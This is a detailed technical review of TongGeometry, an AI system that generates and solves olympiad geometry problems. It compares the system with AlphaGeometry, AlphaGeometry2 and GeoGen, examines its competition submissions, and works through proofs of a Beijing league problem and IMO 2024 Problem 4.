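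| | AlphaGeometry | TongGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 100,000 CPU workers | 10,368 CPU cores |
| Duration | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Total | 7.2 million worker-hours | 7.5 million core-hours |
| Figures | nearly 1 billion | 143 million unique paths |
| Results before removing duplicates | about 500 million theorems | 109 million configurations |
| Unique results | 100 million theorems | 70.7 million configurations |
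| Theorems with auxiliaries | 9 million | 6.7 billion |

The totals are close if one worker corresponds to one core, though the processors may have differed in speed.

In the last row, TongGeometry is ahead by a factor of about 740, but much of this gap could arise because the two groups seem to have collected theorems differently. One figure may contain hundreds of derived facts, yet AlphaGeometry's run produced only about one theorem for every two figures, even before duplicates were removed. Trinh and colleagues don't explain this low yield. They may have kept only a few facts from each figure, whereas TongGeometry kept an average of 95 goals per configuration.

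Counting configurations gives a fairer comparison. AlphaGeometry's 9 million theorems contain at most 9 million different pairs of context and auxiliaries, while TongGeometry kept 70.7 million. By this measure, TongGeometry's collection is nearly eight times as large, and possibly more. TongGeometry used nearly the same amount of computing and about a seventh as many figures.

Much of AlphaGeometry's output was also unusable for auxiliary constructions. Four-fifths of its theorems were duplicates, and 91% of the unique ones needed no auxiliary construction. However, Trinh and colleagues found that training on these theorems first improved the model's suggestions.

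In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues call TongGeometry's collection "the most extensive repository of geometry theorems to date". In the journal version, they claim only "a larger repository" than existing systems had produced with the same budget. The weaker claim is easier to defend because later collections were counted in different units and built with different budgets. AlphaGeometry2, for example, was trained on about 300 million theorems, roughly half of them with auxiliary constructions.

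AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems when trained on its full dataset and 21 when trained on only a fifth of it, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily make a much better solver.

### Past problems or random figures

AlphaGeometry2, like AlphaGeometry, starts from random figures. Chervonyi and colleagues deliberately chose not to guide its generator with human problems, and they name TongGeometry as a system that does use them. They argue that starting from human problems risks contaminating the training data with test problems or close variants of them, and that random figures may lead to kinds of theorems that people haven't explored.

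The risk of contamination depends on how much information the generator gets from the old problems. Chervonyi and colleagues write that TongGeometry relies on existing problem diagrams to guide and filter its data. The preprint describes a weaker reliance, in which the search starts from a blank canvas and uses statistics from the 196 problems. A table of how often problem setters use midpoints or incentres contains almost no information about any single problem. More detailed statistics, such as the frequency of long sequences of actions, could contain much more.

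Zhang and colleagues tested their system on MO-TG-225, a set of 225 olympiad problems. They say they selected these from the same pool of 196 problems that supplied the statistics for guiding the generator, but they don't explain how a pool of 196 can yield 225. The preprint says that none of the test problems appears in the training data. But TongGeometry has an advantage on this test even if no problem leaked, because its generator was adjusted to the kinds of constructions that the test contains and AlphaGeometry's was not. The thirty IMO problems are a fairer comparison if they were not among the 196, but the preprint doesn't list those.

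Evidence for the second reason is mixed. AlphaGeometry's random search rediscovered nearly 20 of the 231 problems in a classical collection, which consists mostly of moderately difficult problems and well-known theorems, but it found none of the thirty IMO problems. Random figures can therefore produce many unfamiliar theorems, but these are not necessarily interesting, so a bias towards human taste is useful in a program meant to propose competition problems.

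Random generation also involves human choices. Trinh and colleagues attribute some of AlphaGeometry's rediscoveries to composite actions, such as taking the centroid or an excentre of a triangle, which people included because they had proved useful in geometry. AlphaGeometry2's developers made further choices, balancing the types of question and raising the share of theorems with auxiliaries from 9% to 50%. They also doubled the size of the random figures, which led to proofs with up to ten times as many steps.

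AlphaGeometry2 can also generate locus problems, which ask how one point moves when another does. To find them, the program records which points determine the position of each new one. For example, if A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, D depends only on B and C. None of the nine kinds of fact in TongGeometry's printed proofs describes movement. A generator's language thus limits what it can discover, whether or not past problems guide it.

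Guiding the search with past problems doesn't seem essential for training a solver, since AlphaGeometry2 also solves all thirty IMO problems after training on random figures. But AlphaGeometry2 had a larger model and a different search, so this doesn't show that random data is equally good. Guidance is more clearly useful for proposing problems, because most random theorems would lack the symmetry that a proposed problem needs.

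It is harder to tell how much the 196 problems contributed to TongGeometry's larger collection, because its generator also differs from AlphaGeometry's in its engine, drawing actions, replay buffer and preference for symmetry. Running the same program with the same budget but without the statistics from those problems would isolate their effect, but the preprint doesn't report such a run.

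## From billions of candidates to competition papers

A competition needs only a handful of problems, so the billions that TongGeometry generates must be narrowed down. Zhang and colleagues scored the candidates automatically, asked two students with olympiad experience to read a batch of them, and sent ten problems to two competitions in 2024. One of the ten appeared on a competition paper.

### Scoring and screening

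GeoGen ranks its output on four qualities that Bak chose from his years of writing such problems. TongGeometry's rubrics follow this example and rate a candidate's difficulty and its suitability for an olympiad. Zhang and colleagues don't give a formula for either. They also say that finding good problems in so large a collection remains unsolved because there is no automatic way to assess them, so the rubrics probably served as a first filter.

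TongGeometry relates difficulty to the length of the proof trace, the list of steps that remains after backward tracing. Finding this length takes almost no computation because every candidate already has a proof. A theorem that the engine proves in a few steps is unlikely to be hard for a contestant, so a minimum length would remove many trivial candidates.

However, the number depends on which proof the engine finds. Its two proofs of Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO use the same auxiliary point but have 33 and 46 steps, so one makes the problem look about 40% harder than the other. The count also leaves out the unproved facts marked zero. A long proof may be routine angle chasing, while a short one can depend on a construction that few people would think of.

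The two readers were a 2023 IMO gold medallist and a student member of the Chinese national team. They examined a batch of candidates from the initial phase of the search, before the competitions' deadlines, so the ten proposals were not chosen from the full 6.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of the batch, so it is unclear how much of the selection was left to the students after the automatic scoring. The students would have done much more of it if they kept ten problems out of several thousand than if they kept ten out of twenty.

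The ten proposals had these goals and outcomes:

| Competition | Proposal | To prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 1 | A point is the midpoint of a segment | Not used |
| Beijing | 2 | Two segments are equal | Set in the competition |
| Beijing | 3 | Four points form a parallelogram | Not used |
| Beijing | 4 | Two lines are parallel | Not used |
| USEMO | 1 | Four points lie on a circle | Returned |
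| USEMO | 2 | Four points lie on a circle | Returned |
| USEMO | 3 | Two segments are equal | Returned |
| USEMO | 4 | Two segments are equal, apparently | Shortlisted, not set |
| USEMO | 5 | When four points lie on a circle | Shortlisted, not set |
| USEMO | 6 | Four points lie on a circle | Returned |

"Beijing" here means the 2024 National High School Mathematics League (Beijing), and USEMO is the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, an online contest. The first four USEMO proposals all begin with a triangle and its incentre, and the first two Beijing proposals begin with a triangle and its altitudes. This repetition could reflect the students' taste, or a search that kept returning to the same few figures.

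### The Beijing problem

The problem on the Beijing paper starts from an acute triangle ABC whose altitudes AD, BE and CF meet at H. It then defines:

- G, the point where the line through F parallel to AC meets the line BC
- O, the centre of the circle through C, F and G
- P, the second point where this circle meets the line AC
- Q, the point where the line through P parallel to DE meets the line AD

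Contestants had to prove that OD = OQ.

A numerical example makes the figure easier to follow. Let A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0). The altitudes end at D = (1, 0), E = (2, 2) and F = (0.4, 1.2). The line AC has slope −1, so the parallel through F meets BC at G = (1.6, 0). The point equally far from C, F and G is O = (2.8, 2.4), and the circle around it meets the line AC again at P = (0.4, 3.6), a little beyond A. DE has slope 2, and a line of that slope through P meets AD at Q = (1, 4.8). Then

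OD² = 1.8² + 2.4² = 9 and OQ² = 1.8² + 2.4² = 9,

so both distances are 3.

For a general proof, one extra point is enough. Let R be the second point where the line PQ meets the circle, and write (l, m) for the full angle from a line l to a line m. Then

(FC, FR) = (PC, PR) = (AC, DE) = (AB, BC) = (FC, AD).

The first equality holds because C, F, P and R lie on one circle. The second holds because PC is the line AC and PR is parallel to DE. The angles ADB and AEB are right angles, so A, B, D and E also lie on one circle, which gives the third equality, (AC, DE) = (AB, BC). The last holds because FC is perpendicular to AB and AD is perpendicular to BC. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that FR is parallel to AD.

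Reflecting the figure in the perpendicular bisector of FR swaps F and R and maps the line AD to itself. The altitude AD of the acute triangle bisects the angle between DE and DF, so the reflection turns the direction of DF into that of DE. The line FD therefore lands on the line RQ, and D lands on Q. Since O is equally far from F and R, it lies on the mirror line, so OD = OQ. In the numerical example, PQ is tangent to the circle, so R and P are the same point, and the line FP is indeed vertical, like AD.

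This proof is short, and a solver who has R needs only standard facts about circles and altitudes. The hard part is thinking of R, or of another construction that serves the same purpose, and the number of steps barely reflects that difficulty.

### From the submission to the printed paper

The submitted statement describes the same figure with the corners A and C exchanged. The extra point is on AB instead of BC, the circle passes through A instead of C, and the goal is to prove that IF = IK. The letters run from A to K in the order of construction, as expected from a program. The printed version uses letters that contestants would recognise, such as H for the point where the altitudes meet and O for the centre of a circle. It also uses the explicit wording "line AC" and "line AD", which matters because P and Q can fall outside the triangle, as they do in the example. The paper includes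 a drawing.

Neither version uses the meeting point of the altitudes after naming it. TongGeometry may have a single drawing action that produces this point together with the feet D, E and F, which would explain why it is named. A problem setter could have deleted the point, although leaving it in does no harm.

So the committee changed the problem's presentation but not its geometry. Only one of the paper's four problems was geometry, so the committee could have used at most one of the team's four proposals. The other problems were an inequality, a question about scheduling matches between teams, and one about prime factors. The geometry problem came second. The first two problems were worth 40 points each and the last two 50, so the committee probably considered it one of the two easier problems.

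According to its heading, the exam paper is the second paper of the preliminary round in the Beijing division. Zhang and colleagues describe the competition as a qualifying one for the Chinese national team, which is true only indirectly. After the preliminary come the league's main round, the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and a national training team, which itself has two stages of selection. Peking University's *北京代表队二人入选第 65 届 IMO 中国国家队* (2024) reports that two Beijing students joined the team for that year's IMO when the second stage of training closed on 29 March 2024. Beijing had placed two or more students on the team in only five earlier years. Most people who sit the Beijing preliminary are therefore a long way from the IMO.

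### The USEMO shortlist

The home page *US Ersatz Math Olympiad* describes USEMO as a proof-writing competition open to all middle and high school students in the United States. The organisers aim to make it about as hard as the IMO. They run it online, largely on an honour system, and separately from the Mathematical Association of America's official olympiad. Anyone not eligible to compete may propose problems. Proposals for the 2024 contest were due by 10 May, and the contest took place on 26 and 27 October.

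The evidence that two proposals made the shortlist is an email from the organiser, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that he had "workshopped" some proposals and edited the statements of the fourth, fifth and sixth "a lot". He would "probably" try the fourth and fifth on the shortlist. About half of that year's shortlist was already geometry, most of it hard. The two would therefore face competition, but the team "might get lucky". He left out the sixth because he had plenty of geometry at that level and a small panel of reviewers. The team would hear about the two shortlisted problems in roughly two months, and could use the other four as it liked.

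At this stage, a place on the shortlist therefore meant that the organiser, Evan Chen, thought a problem worth his reviewers' time. This was still an expert's judgement, since Chen, who directed the contest, coaches the US team and has written a textbook on olympiad geometry.

Neither problem was on the final paper. USEMO (2024), the official problem sheet, has two geometry problems. Problem 3 involves two points on a triangle's circumcircle at which the segment from A to the incentre subtends an angle of 45°. Problem 5 concerns a circle through two points where the incircle touches the sides. The fourth TongGeometry proposal has two circles through the incentre and the point where the incircle touches AB, one also passing through A and the other through B. The fifth starts from two parallelograms built on a triangle. An unofficial collection, MathDB's *2024 USEMO*, credits Problem 3 to Matsvei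 Zorka and Problem 5 to Kornpholkrit Weraarchakul. It credits none of the six problems to a member of the TongGeometry team.

An organiser can hold a good problem over for another year, but there is no sign that this happened in 2025. In *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, Chen (2025) thanks everyone who had at least one problem on that year's shortlist. The list names about twenty people, none of whom wrote the TongGeometry preprint.

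The fifth proposal also shows how much people can add to a machine's theorem. In a triangle ABC, let D and E be the points that make ABCD and ACBE parallelograms. A line through A meets the circle centered at E through A again at Q, and the circle centered at D through A again at P. Let Q′ be the reflection of Q in B, P′ the reflection of P in C, and F the point where DC and EB meet. The task is to find how the lines PQ and AF must be related for D, E, Q′ and P′ to lie on one circle. The answer is that they must be perpendicular or coincide.

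TongGeometry's engine derives facts about one fixed figure. It could draw the line perpendicular to AF and derive that the four points lie on a circle, but it cannot express that this happens only for certain lines. A person probably turned the one-way theorem into a question with an unknown answer, so the solution must also rule out every other line. Requiring the triangle to have three different side lengths excludes the degenerate case AB = AC, in which the line AF is tangent to both circles at A, so P and Q both coincide with A and no longer determine a line.

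The CoRe Lab of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence sponsored the contest in 2024 and 2025. Several of TongGeometry's authors belong to the institute, though the preprint declares no competing interests. The sponsorship is relevant to whether the shortlisting counts as independent recognition, but nothing suggests that it led to favourable treatment. Chen returned four of the six proposals at once, and the contest did not use the other two.

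### Known theorems among the discoveries

The first of the four Beijing proposals is to prove that N, the centre of the circle through the feet of the altitudes, is the midpoint of AP. This is a known theorem, and is the example used earlier to explain backward tracing.

Geometers call that circle the nine-point circle, because it also passes through the midpoints of the three sides and the midpoints of HA, HB and HC. Zhang and colleagues cite an 1892 history of it. In the triangle from the numerical example, H is (1, 1) and P, the centre of the circle through B, C and H, is (2, −1). The midpoint of A and P is (1.5, 1), and its squared distance from each of D, E and F is 1.25. Since the theorem holds at every corner, a half-turn about N maps triangle ABC onto the triangle formed by the three circle centres.

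Zhang and colleagues present this lemma as a sign that the search finds theorems people value, but they also sent it to a competition. A well-known lemma makes a poor competition problem because a contestant who has seen it can write down the proof from memory. It still passed the rubrics and the two readers, who may have recognised it and judged it suitable for a preliminary round anyway.

The other prominent rediscovery is the mixtilinear incircle figure, which olympiad students learn from special handouts. It appeared among the starting points in the replay buffer. In a triangle ABC with incentre I, TongGeometry reached the figure's two arc midpoints by an ordinary construction, taking the centres of the circles through A, C, I and through A, B, I. The line through I perpendicular to AI meets AB and AC where the mixtilinear incircle touches them.

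A famous figure doesn't guarantee a good problem. Chen, who called this one the "richest configuration", once tried to find a problem in it by hand. In *Writing Olympiad Geometry*, written as vEnhance (2014), he describes spending an evening on the figure. He joined a point where the mixtilinear incircle touches another circle or line to the point where the altitudes meet, hoping to find something, and after two hours he had nothing. The best argument for searching by machine is that a program can make thousands of such attempts.

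The rediscoveries are good evidence that the search reaches parts of geometry that people find interesting, but they are little help in estimating how much of the collection is new. TongGeometry's filters compare its problems with one another, so a theorem that is unique in the collection may still appear in a textbook. To estimate the share of new theorems, someone would have to draw a random sample and search the literature for each one, including versions that use different letters or appear as a step in a longer proof.

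None of the 225 test problems appears in the training data, which is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. If Zhang and colleagues removed any matches, we can't infer anything about the search from their absence. If there were none to remove, then the search produced 6.7 billion problems but none of the 225 that people had thought worth setting, even though statistics from past problems had guided it. The space of possible problems would then be so large that most of the collection is probably new, though mainly in the sense that nobody had written those problems down.

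The best evidence that the ten proposals are novel is that the Beijing committee used one. Committees try hard to avoid problems that contestants may have seen, so its members presumably didn't recognise it, though they could have missed an obscure source.

### GeoGen's earlier problems

TongGeometry was not the first program to have a problem used in an olympiad. Zhang and colleagues themselves name GeoGen as the only other program known to propose olympiad geometry, and its record is longer than theirs. Besides its part in Problem 4 of the 2022 IMO, GeoGen contributed to problems at these competitions:

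- the Iranian Geometry Olympiad of 2020, which used the program's statement unchanged
- the Czech-Polish-Slovak Match in 2020, with slightly different wording, and again in 2021, unchanged
- the Middle European Mathematical Olympiad of 2021, where people generalised the program's theorem after solving it

It also supplied two problems on the 2020 IMO shortlist, one in a generalised form. One of TongGeometry's problems appeared in a regional preliminary, and two were on a shortlist.

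Like GeoGen, the search that produced TongGeometry's proposals draws figures and tests them against fixed rules. It uses frequencies from past problems as a guide. The team later trained language models on the search's output to solve problems. Excluding GeoGen from AI as an ordinary search program would therefore exclude this search too, so it would not make TongGeometry's proposals the first olympiad problems from AI.

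TongGeometry still differs from GeoGen in that each problem it proposed came with a derivation, whereas people have to prove GeoGen's harder theorems. A readable proof lets a competition committee check that a problem is true and that a contestant can solve it with school methods. TongGeometry may well be the first program to supply both a problem used in a competition and a synthetic proof of it with auxiliary constructions. This is a narrower claim than saying it was the first program to generate a competition problem.

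### Other tests of quality

AlphaGeometry solved three of the ten proposals, which suggests that most of them were beyond the best published geometry solver of early 2024. Zhang and colleagues don't say which three, so the Beijing problem may or may not be among them. In the same preprint, AlphaGeometry solved 102 of 225 older olympiad problems. At that rate, it would solve three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that the proposals are unusually hard. AlphaGeometry can also fail on a problem because its language describes the figure awkwardly, which has no bearing on how hard a contestant would find it.

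A solver's failures don't measure elegance either. The team writes in the journal version, as quoted in Peking University's reprint, that original, elegant problems require an aesthetic sense that programs rarely capture. Only people can judge elegance at present, and they can do so more systematically than by accepting or rejecting ten submissions.

One later project shows how. *Towards Generating Controllable and Solvable Geometry Problem by Leveraging Symbolic Deduction Engine* (2025) describes a generator whose output went to three experts in designing geometry problems. Two of them rated each problem on how readable it was, whether it could be solved, and how well it matched what the user had requested. Where they disagreed, the third decided. The developers compared the full generator with a version that lacked its checking stage and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model:

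| Generator | Readability, first scale (1–5) | Solvability, yes/no scale (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.31 | 0.90 |
| Without checking | 4.18 | 0.89 |
| With checking | 4.53 | 0.96 |

They also generated one problem per request and rated it, instead of making several and keeping the best, so the scores reflect the generator's usual output. TongGeometry's ten proposals had gone through automatic scoring and two expert readers before any committee saw them, so they can't be used to judge a typical candidate among the 6.7 billion.

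The experts' ratings in this table come from GeoQA, a collection of school geometry questions, which are far easier than olympiad problems. The ratings also don't cover beauty or surprise, and novelty matters much less in a school exercise. But olympiad setters could use the same procedure to rate a random sample of TongGeometry's problems, mixed with GeoGen's and with human proposals, without knowing where each one came from. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. They also don't give the rate at which the two competitions accept proposals from people, so there is no human baseline for one success in ten.

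## How it solves a given problem

The problem statement gives TongGeometry the figure and the goal, leaving only the auxiliary constructions to be chosen. Two language models guide that choice, and the engine makes the deductions.

### The solving loop

A problem goes through these steps:

1. Someone translates the statement into TongGeometry's language, as a list of drawing actions and one goal.
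2. The engine derives every fact it can. If the goal is among them, backward tracing gives the proof and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the policy model reads the figure and the goal and suggests constructions to add.
4. The value model estimates how many more constructions each enlarged figure will need before the engine can reach the goal.
5. The program continues with the figures that have the best estimates, runs the engine on them, and returns to step 3 if the goal is still missing.

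Zhang and colleagues explain what the two models do but not the details of the search, such as how many suggestions the policy model makes at a time, how many figures the program keeps, and whether the engine runs before or after the ranking. The order affects the speed. According to *Seed-Prover*, Seed-Geometry runs its engine on every suggestion immediately and ranks only the figures that fail. Its engine is fast enough for this and runs on ordinary processors while the graphics cards produce the next suggestions. TongGeometry's engine is slower, so ranking first would avoid many useless runs.

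The search needs several suggestions at each stage because the most probable one often doesn't lead to a proof. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2 without a search tree on 26 IMO problems that require auxiliary constructions. It solved two using only its most probable output and nine using 32 varied outputs per problem.

### From generated problems to training examples

The policy model learns from the problems the generator found. In the earlier example about point N, whose proof needed the circumcentre O, the question is the context and goal, and the answer is "add O".

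Zhang and colleagues don't print their training format, but their description of the two models suggests how a problem with two auxiliaries, a₁ and a₂, would be used:

| Figure so far | Policy model should suggest | Value model should estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Context | a₁ | 2 |
| Context and a₁ | a₂ | 1 |
| Context, a₁ and a₂ | nothing | 0 |

The paper calls the value model's training process-based, meaning it covers every intermediate step and not just the final result. Such training usually requires people to label each step, but the generator has already recorded which constructions the proof needs, so counting those that remain gives each step's label.

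The team fine-tuned both models, training existing language models further on geometry. They probably started from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing program code, since the preprint cites it and a figure written as a list of drawing actions resembles a short program. It is unclear how much the earlier training helped. Chervonyi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3.3-billion-parameter model that had already learned mathematics, and it solved about as many IMO problems as a model of the same size trained only on their geometry data. Those two models made somewhat different suggestions, so using both was still worthwhile.

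TongGeometry's training examples for the policy model include the goal, since one figure may need different additions for different theorems. ByteDance's team left the goal out of Seed-Geometry's examples and found that this made both training and solving more manageable. Omitting the goal also shrinks the training set, because TongGeometry has about 95 goals for every pair of context and auxiliaries. However, a model that isn't given the goal has to spread its suggestions over everything that might be useful in the figure.

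AlphaGeometry2 takes the opposite approach. Its language model receives the goal and three lists of facts: those the engine has derived, those that would follow if the goal were true, and those that hold numerically in the drawing but that the engine has not derived. A fact on the third list may show where the proof is stuck.

### Probability and distance

Zhang and colleagues call their method "actor-critic style" inference. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The actor chooses a move, and the critic estimates how good the resulting position is. Programs that play Go use a similar pair of networks, and Zhang and colleagues say this approach inspired later theorem provers. TongGeometry divides the work in the same way, but the preprint doesn't describe any training on the system's own attempts to solve problems. Chervonyi and colleagues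 say explicitly that AlphaGeometry2 uses no reinforcement learning.

A solver can also do without a critic and rank figures by the policy model's own probabilities, as AlphaGeometry and Seed-Geometry do. If a path adds the constructions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, its score is

L = log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ),

where each probability depends on the goal, if the model reads it, and on the figure at that point. The score is high when each construction is typical of the proofs in the training data, whether or not the path has come any closer to the goal.

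Suppose one path adds two midpoints, each with probability 0.3, so the path has probability 0.09. Another path reflects a point, with probability 0.04, and then draws a circle, with probability 0.5, so the path has probability 0.02. Ranking by probability puts the midpoint path first. But if the value model estimates that the midpoint path needs three more constructions and the other path only one, ranking by value puts the other path first. The value model can therefore keep an unusual construction that would otherwise drop out of the search.

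The probability score also favours short paths when a search compares paths of different lengths because, as *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) points out, the score can only fall as a path grows. AlphaGeometry's beam search mostly avoids this problem because it compares paths with the same number of additions.

An earlier experiment with the proof language Lean gives some idea of the benefit. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), a prover that ranked by probability proved 46.7% of a set of statements from Lean's mathematical library in one attempt, while a version that ranked by the predicted size of the remaining proof proved 56.3%. The second version had also trained on proofs found by the first, so the ranking may not account for the whole gain. On a set of competition-style problems, the rates were nearly equal, at 28.4% and 28.5%, which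 suggests that a value model may be much less useful on unfamiliar material.

A program can also combine the two measures. *LeanProgress* (2025) describes a search that scores a state s by

C(s) = αN(s) + (1 − α)P(s),

where N is based on the predicted number of remaining steps and P on the policy's probabilities. With α = 0.2, the probabilities still carry most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether TongGeometry combines the two or ranks by the value estimate alone.

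*LEVER* (2026) describes a prover that still uses value estimates. A language model assigns each open goal to one of seven ranges of proof length. The program then uses a fifth of the range's middle value, deliberately underestimating the length so that it explores shorter proofs.

In geometry, a value model has to make fine distinctions because a good and a bad suggestion often differ by a single step. A useless point leaves every earlier fact about the figure true, whereas a bad move in Go can lose the game. If a proof needs two more constructions, it still needs at most two after a useless one, and it needs one after a useful one. An error of one or two steps in the model's estimates is therefore enough to rank the suggestions in the wrong order.

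### Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO

TongGeometry's two proofs of this problem have already supplied examples of the engine's notation. The full statement describes a triangle ABC with AB < AC < BC and incentre I, and defines:

- X, the point on BC other than C for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle
- Y, the point on BC other than B for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle
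- P, the second point where the line AI meets the circumcircle of ABC
- K and L, the midpoints of AC and AB

Contestants had to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

TongGeometry's figure contains four more points. The incircle touches AC at E and AB at F, and e and f are the points diametrically opposite E and F. The tangent through X therefore touches the circle at e, and the tangent through Y touches it at f.

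A right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 makes the figure easy to draw. With A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4), the other points are:

- I = (1, 1), K = (0, 2) and L = (1.5, 0)
- e = (2, 1) and f = (1, 2)
- X = (2, 4/3), Y = (1.5, 2) and P = (3.5, 3.5)

The angle KIL is about 161.6° and the angle YPX about 18.4°.

The two angles are hard to relate because K and L come from the sides of the triangle, while X, Y and P come from tangents and a circle. TongGeometry's shorter proof connects them by extending AI beyond I by its own length to a point Z, which is (2, 2) in the example. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, calls this the most important point to add because it removes K and L from the problem. K and I are the midpoints of AC and AZ, so triangle AKI is a half-size copy of triangle ACZ. Triangle ALI is a half-size copy of triangle ABZ in the same way, so facts about K and L can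 be restated as facts about C and B.

The engine first shows that Z lies on both tangents. A half-turn about I takes A to Z and F to f, so triangles AFI and ZfI are congruent. AB touches the incircle at F, so angle AFI is a right angle, and therefore angle ZfI is too. The tangent Yf is also perpendicular to If at f, so Y, f and Z lie on one line (step 19). The same argument with E and e puts X, e and Z on one line (step 20). In the example, the two lines are y = 2 and x = 2.

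The proof next identifies two circles. Z lies on the line PA and YZ is parallel to AB, so the full angles PZY and PAB are equal. The full angle PCY also equals PAB, because A, B, C and P lie on the circumcircle and Y lies on BC. PZY and PCY are therefore equal, so C, Y, P and Z lie on one circle (step 25). In the same way, B, X, P and Z lie on another (step 27).

Chen reaches the first circle through a different pair of angles. In full angles,

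ZYC = ABC = APC = ZPC.

The first equality holds because ZY is parallel to AB, the second because A, B, C and P lie on the circumcircle, and the third because A, Z and P lie on one line.

The rest is angle chasing. The half-size triangles give AIK = PZC and AIL = PZB, and the circles move these angles from Z to Y and X:

AIK = PZC = PYC = PYX,

AIL = PZB = PXB = PXY.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives KIL = XPY, by the calculation shown earlier for the engine's last step.

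In ordinary angles, this result means that KIL and YPX either add up to 180° or are equal, depending on whether they turn in the same direction. Chen determines which is true from the condition on the side lengths, which ensures that B, X, Y and C lie in that order and that Z is on the other side of BC from A. TongGeometry's printed proofs stop at the full-angle equality, so a contestant would have to add this argument.

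### The same point by another route

TongGeometry's longer proof defines Z as the intersection of the lines Xe and Yf. This makes the two collinearities part of the construction, but the engine has to prove that I is the midpoint of AZ.

The proof starts by showing that A, I and Z lie on one line. The tangents Ze and Zf make right angles with Ie and If, so I, Z, e and f lie on one circle (step 5). The angles ZIe and Zfe are therefore equal. The engine combines this with the known equality AIe = Yfe to get AIZ = YfZ (step 12). Since Y, f and Z lie on one line, the full angle YfZ is zero, so AIZ is zero too (step 21).

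Triangles AEF and Zfe are similar, and the chords EF and ef have the same length, so AE equals Zf (step 11). Triangles AEI and ZfI then have two pairs of equal sides with a right angle between them, so they are congruent (step 20). AI therefore equals IZ, and I is the midpoint of AZ (step 27). The rest of the proof uses the same half-size triangles and the same two circles.

The longer proof illustrates a weakness of ranking by probability. If the policy model gives a useful point a total probability of 0.1 but splits it equally between two descriptions of that point, each description gets 0.05 and may rank below a worse suggestion. A good value model would give the resulting diagram the same favourable estimate whichever description was used.

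Zhang and colleagues noticed afterwards that one of the official solutions adds the same point. They write that few solutions were available when they trained TongGeometry. The starting model also predates the contest by about eight months if it was DeepSeek-Coder, which came out in November 2023. Copying therefore seems unlikely. Xianbang Wang, a gold medallist at the same contest, judged both proofs correct, but the preprint doesn't report a mark out of seven.

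According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry2 solved the problem by adding a different point, W, on line BI such that angle AWB is 90°. Google calls this point E, but here E is the point where the incircle touches AC. In the 3-4-5 triangle, W is (0.6, 1.2).

W gives the midpoint L a role in the proof. Because AWB is a right angle, L is equally far from A and W, and the angle ALW equals the triangle's angle at B. P is equally far from I and C, and the angle IPC also equals the angle at B. The triangles ALW and IPC are therefore similar. Another similar pair is ABW and YBI. By comparing ratios of sides, AlphaGeometry2 then shows that AKI is similar to BPY and ALI to CPX, which gives

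∠AIK = ∠BYP and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.

The sum of these angles is KIL on one side and 180° − YPX on the other, which proves the statement.

Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave this proof the full seven points. Chervonyi and colleagues present it as an example of superhuman creativity, and say that contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. W is the more surprising choice because it isn't symmetric in B and C, which play matching roles in the figure. But that doesn't necessarily make it the better choice. Chen's proof uses Z, which is symmetric in B and C, and takes only a few lines with no trigonometry.

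### What the value model adds

Zhang and colleagues ran TongGeometry with and without its value model on both test sets:

| Version | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| Engine and policy model | 28 | 177 |
| Engine, policy model and value model | 30 | 183 |

Most of the improvement comes from the policy model, which adds 10 problems on the first set and 76 on the second. The value model adds two and six, which the preprint gives as gains of 7.1% and 3.4% over the scores without it. As shares of all the problems in each set, these gains are 6.7 and 2.7 percentage points.

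The two IMO problems are Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 6 of 2008, the final problems of those years' exams. Zhang and colleagues call them the hardest in the benchmark and consider the value model instrumental in solving them. This fits the idea that a value model helps when a proof needs constructions that the policy model rates as unlikely.

However, two problems are very little evidence. Suppose the value model made no difference in general, and any problem solved by only one version was equally likely to be solved by either. The full system would still be the one to solve both such problems a quarter of the time.

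The six extra problems on the larger set are stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many problems the full system lost as well as gained. If it solved six new problems and lost none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only once in 64 times. If it solved nine new ones and lost three, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The preprint reports only the totals and doesn't mention repeated runs.

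Each system also had a limit of 90 minutes per problem, so a failure may mean that the search was too slow. Zhang and colleagues publish solving times for the full system but not for the version without the value model, which might have solved the two IMO problems with more time or more processors. Zhang and colleagues describe the value model as a way to get the last bit of performance from limited hardware, in their case 32 processor cores and one graphics card.

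Later results support this narrower view. *Seed-Prover* reports that Seed-Geometry and AlphaGeometry2 both solve the two problems. Neither uses a value model, so a value model is not the only way to solve them. Both systems have much faster engines than TongGeometry and can search more widely.

ByteDance's team had also trained a value model for Seed-Geometry, starting from its finished policy model, but dropped it because large errors in its estimates could make an extensive search worse. The number of such errors grows with the size of the search. If a value model wrongly gave its best score to 2% of hopeless figures, it would do so for one in a search with 50 of them but for 100 in a search with 5,000, enough to crowd out the useful figures.

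Some of these errors may come from the training data. Backward tracing removes every construction that a proof doesn't need, so the generated problems contain only useful auxiliaries, whereas most figures in a real search also contain useless ones. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* addressed a similar gap by training on goals that its prover had visited but failed to prove, labelled with an infinite proof size. In geometry, one could instead add useless points to the training figures and leave the estimates unchanged. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Seed-Prover* mentions doing this.

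### Where the solver fails

TongGeometry left 42 of the 225 olympiad problems unsolved. Zhang and colleagues don't list them, but they report that the models are still poor at building a series of related constructions and that the system fails on problems that need several new points. They suspect the cause is a shortage of examples, since the number of training problems falls exponentially as the number of constructions rises.

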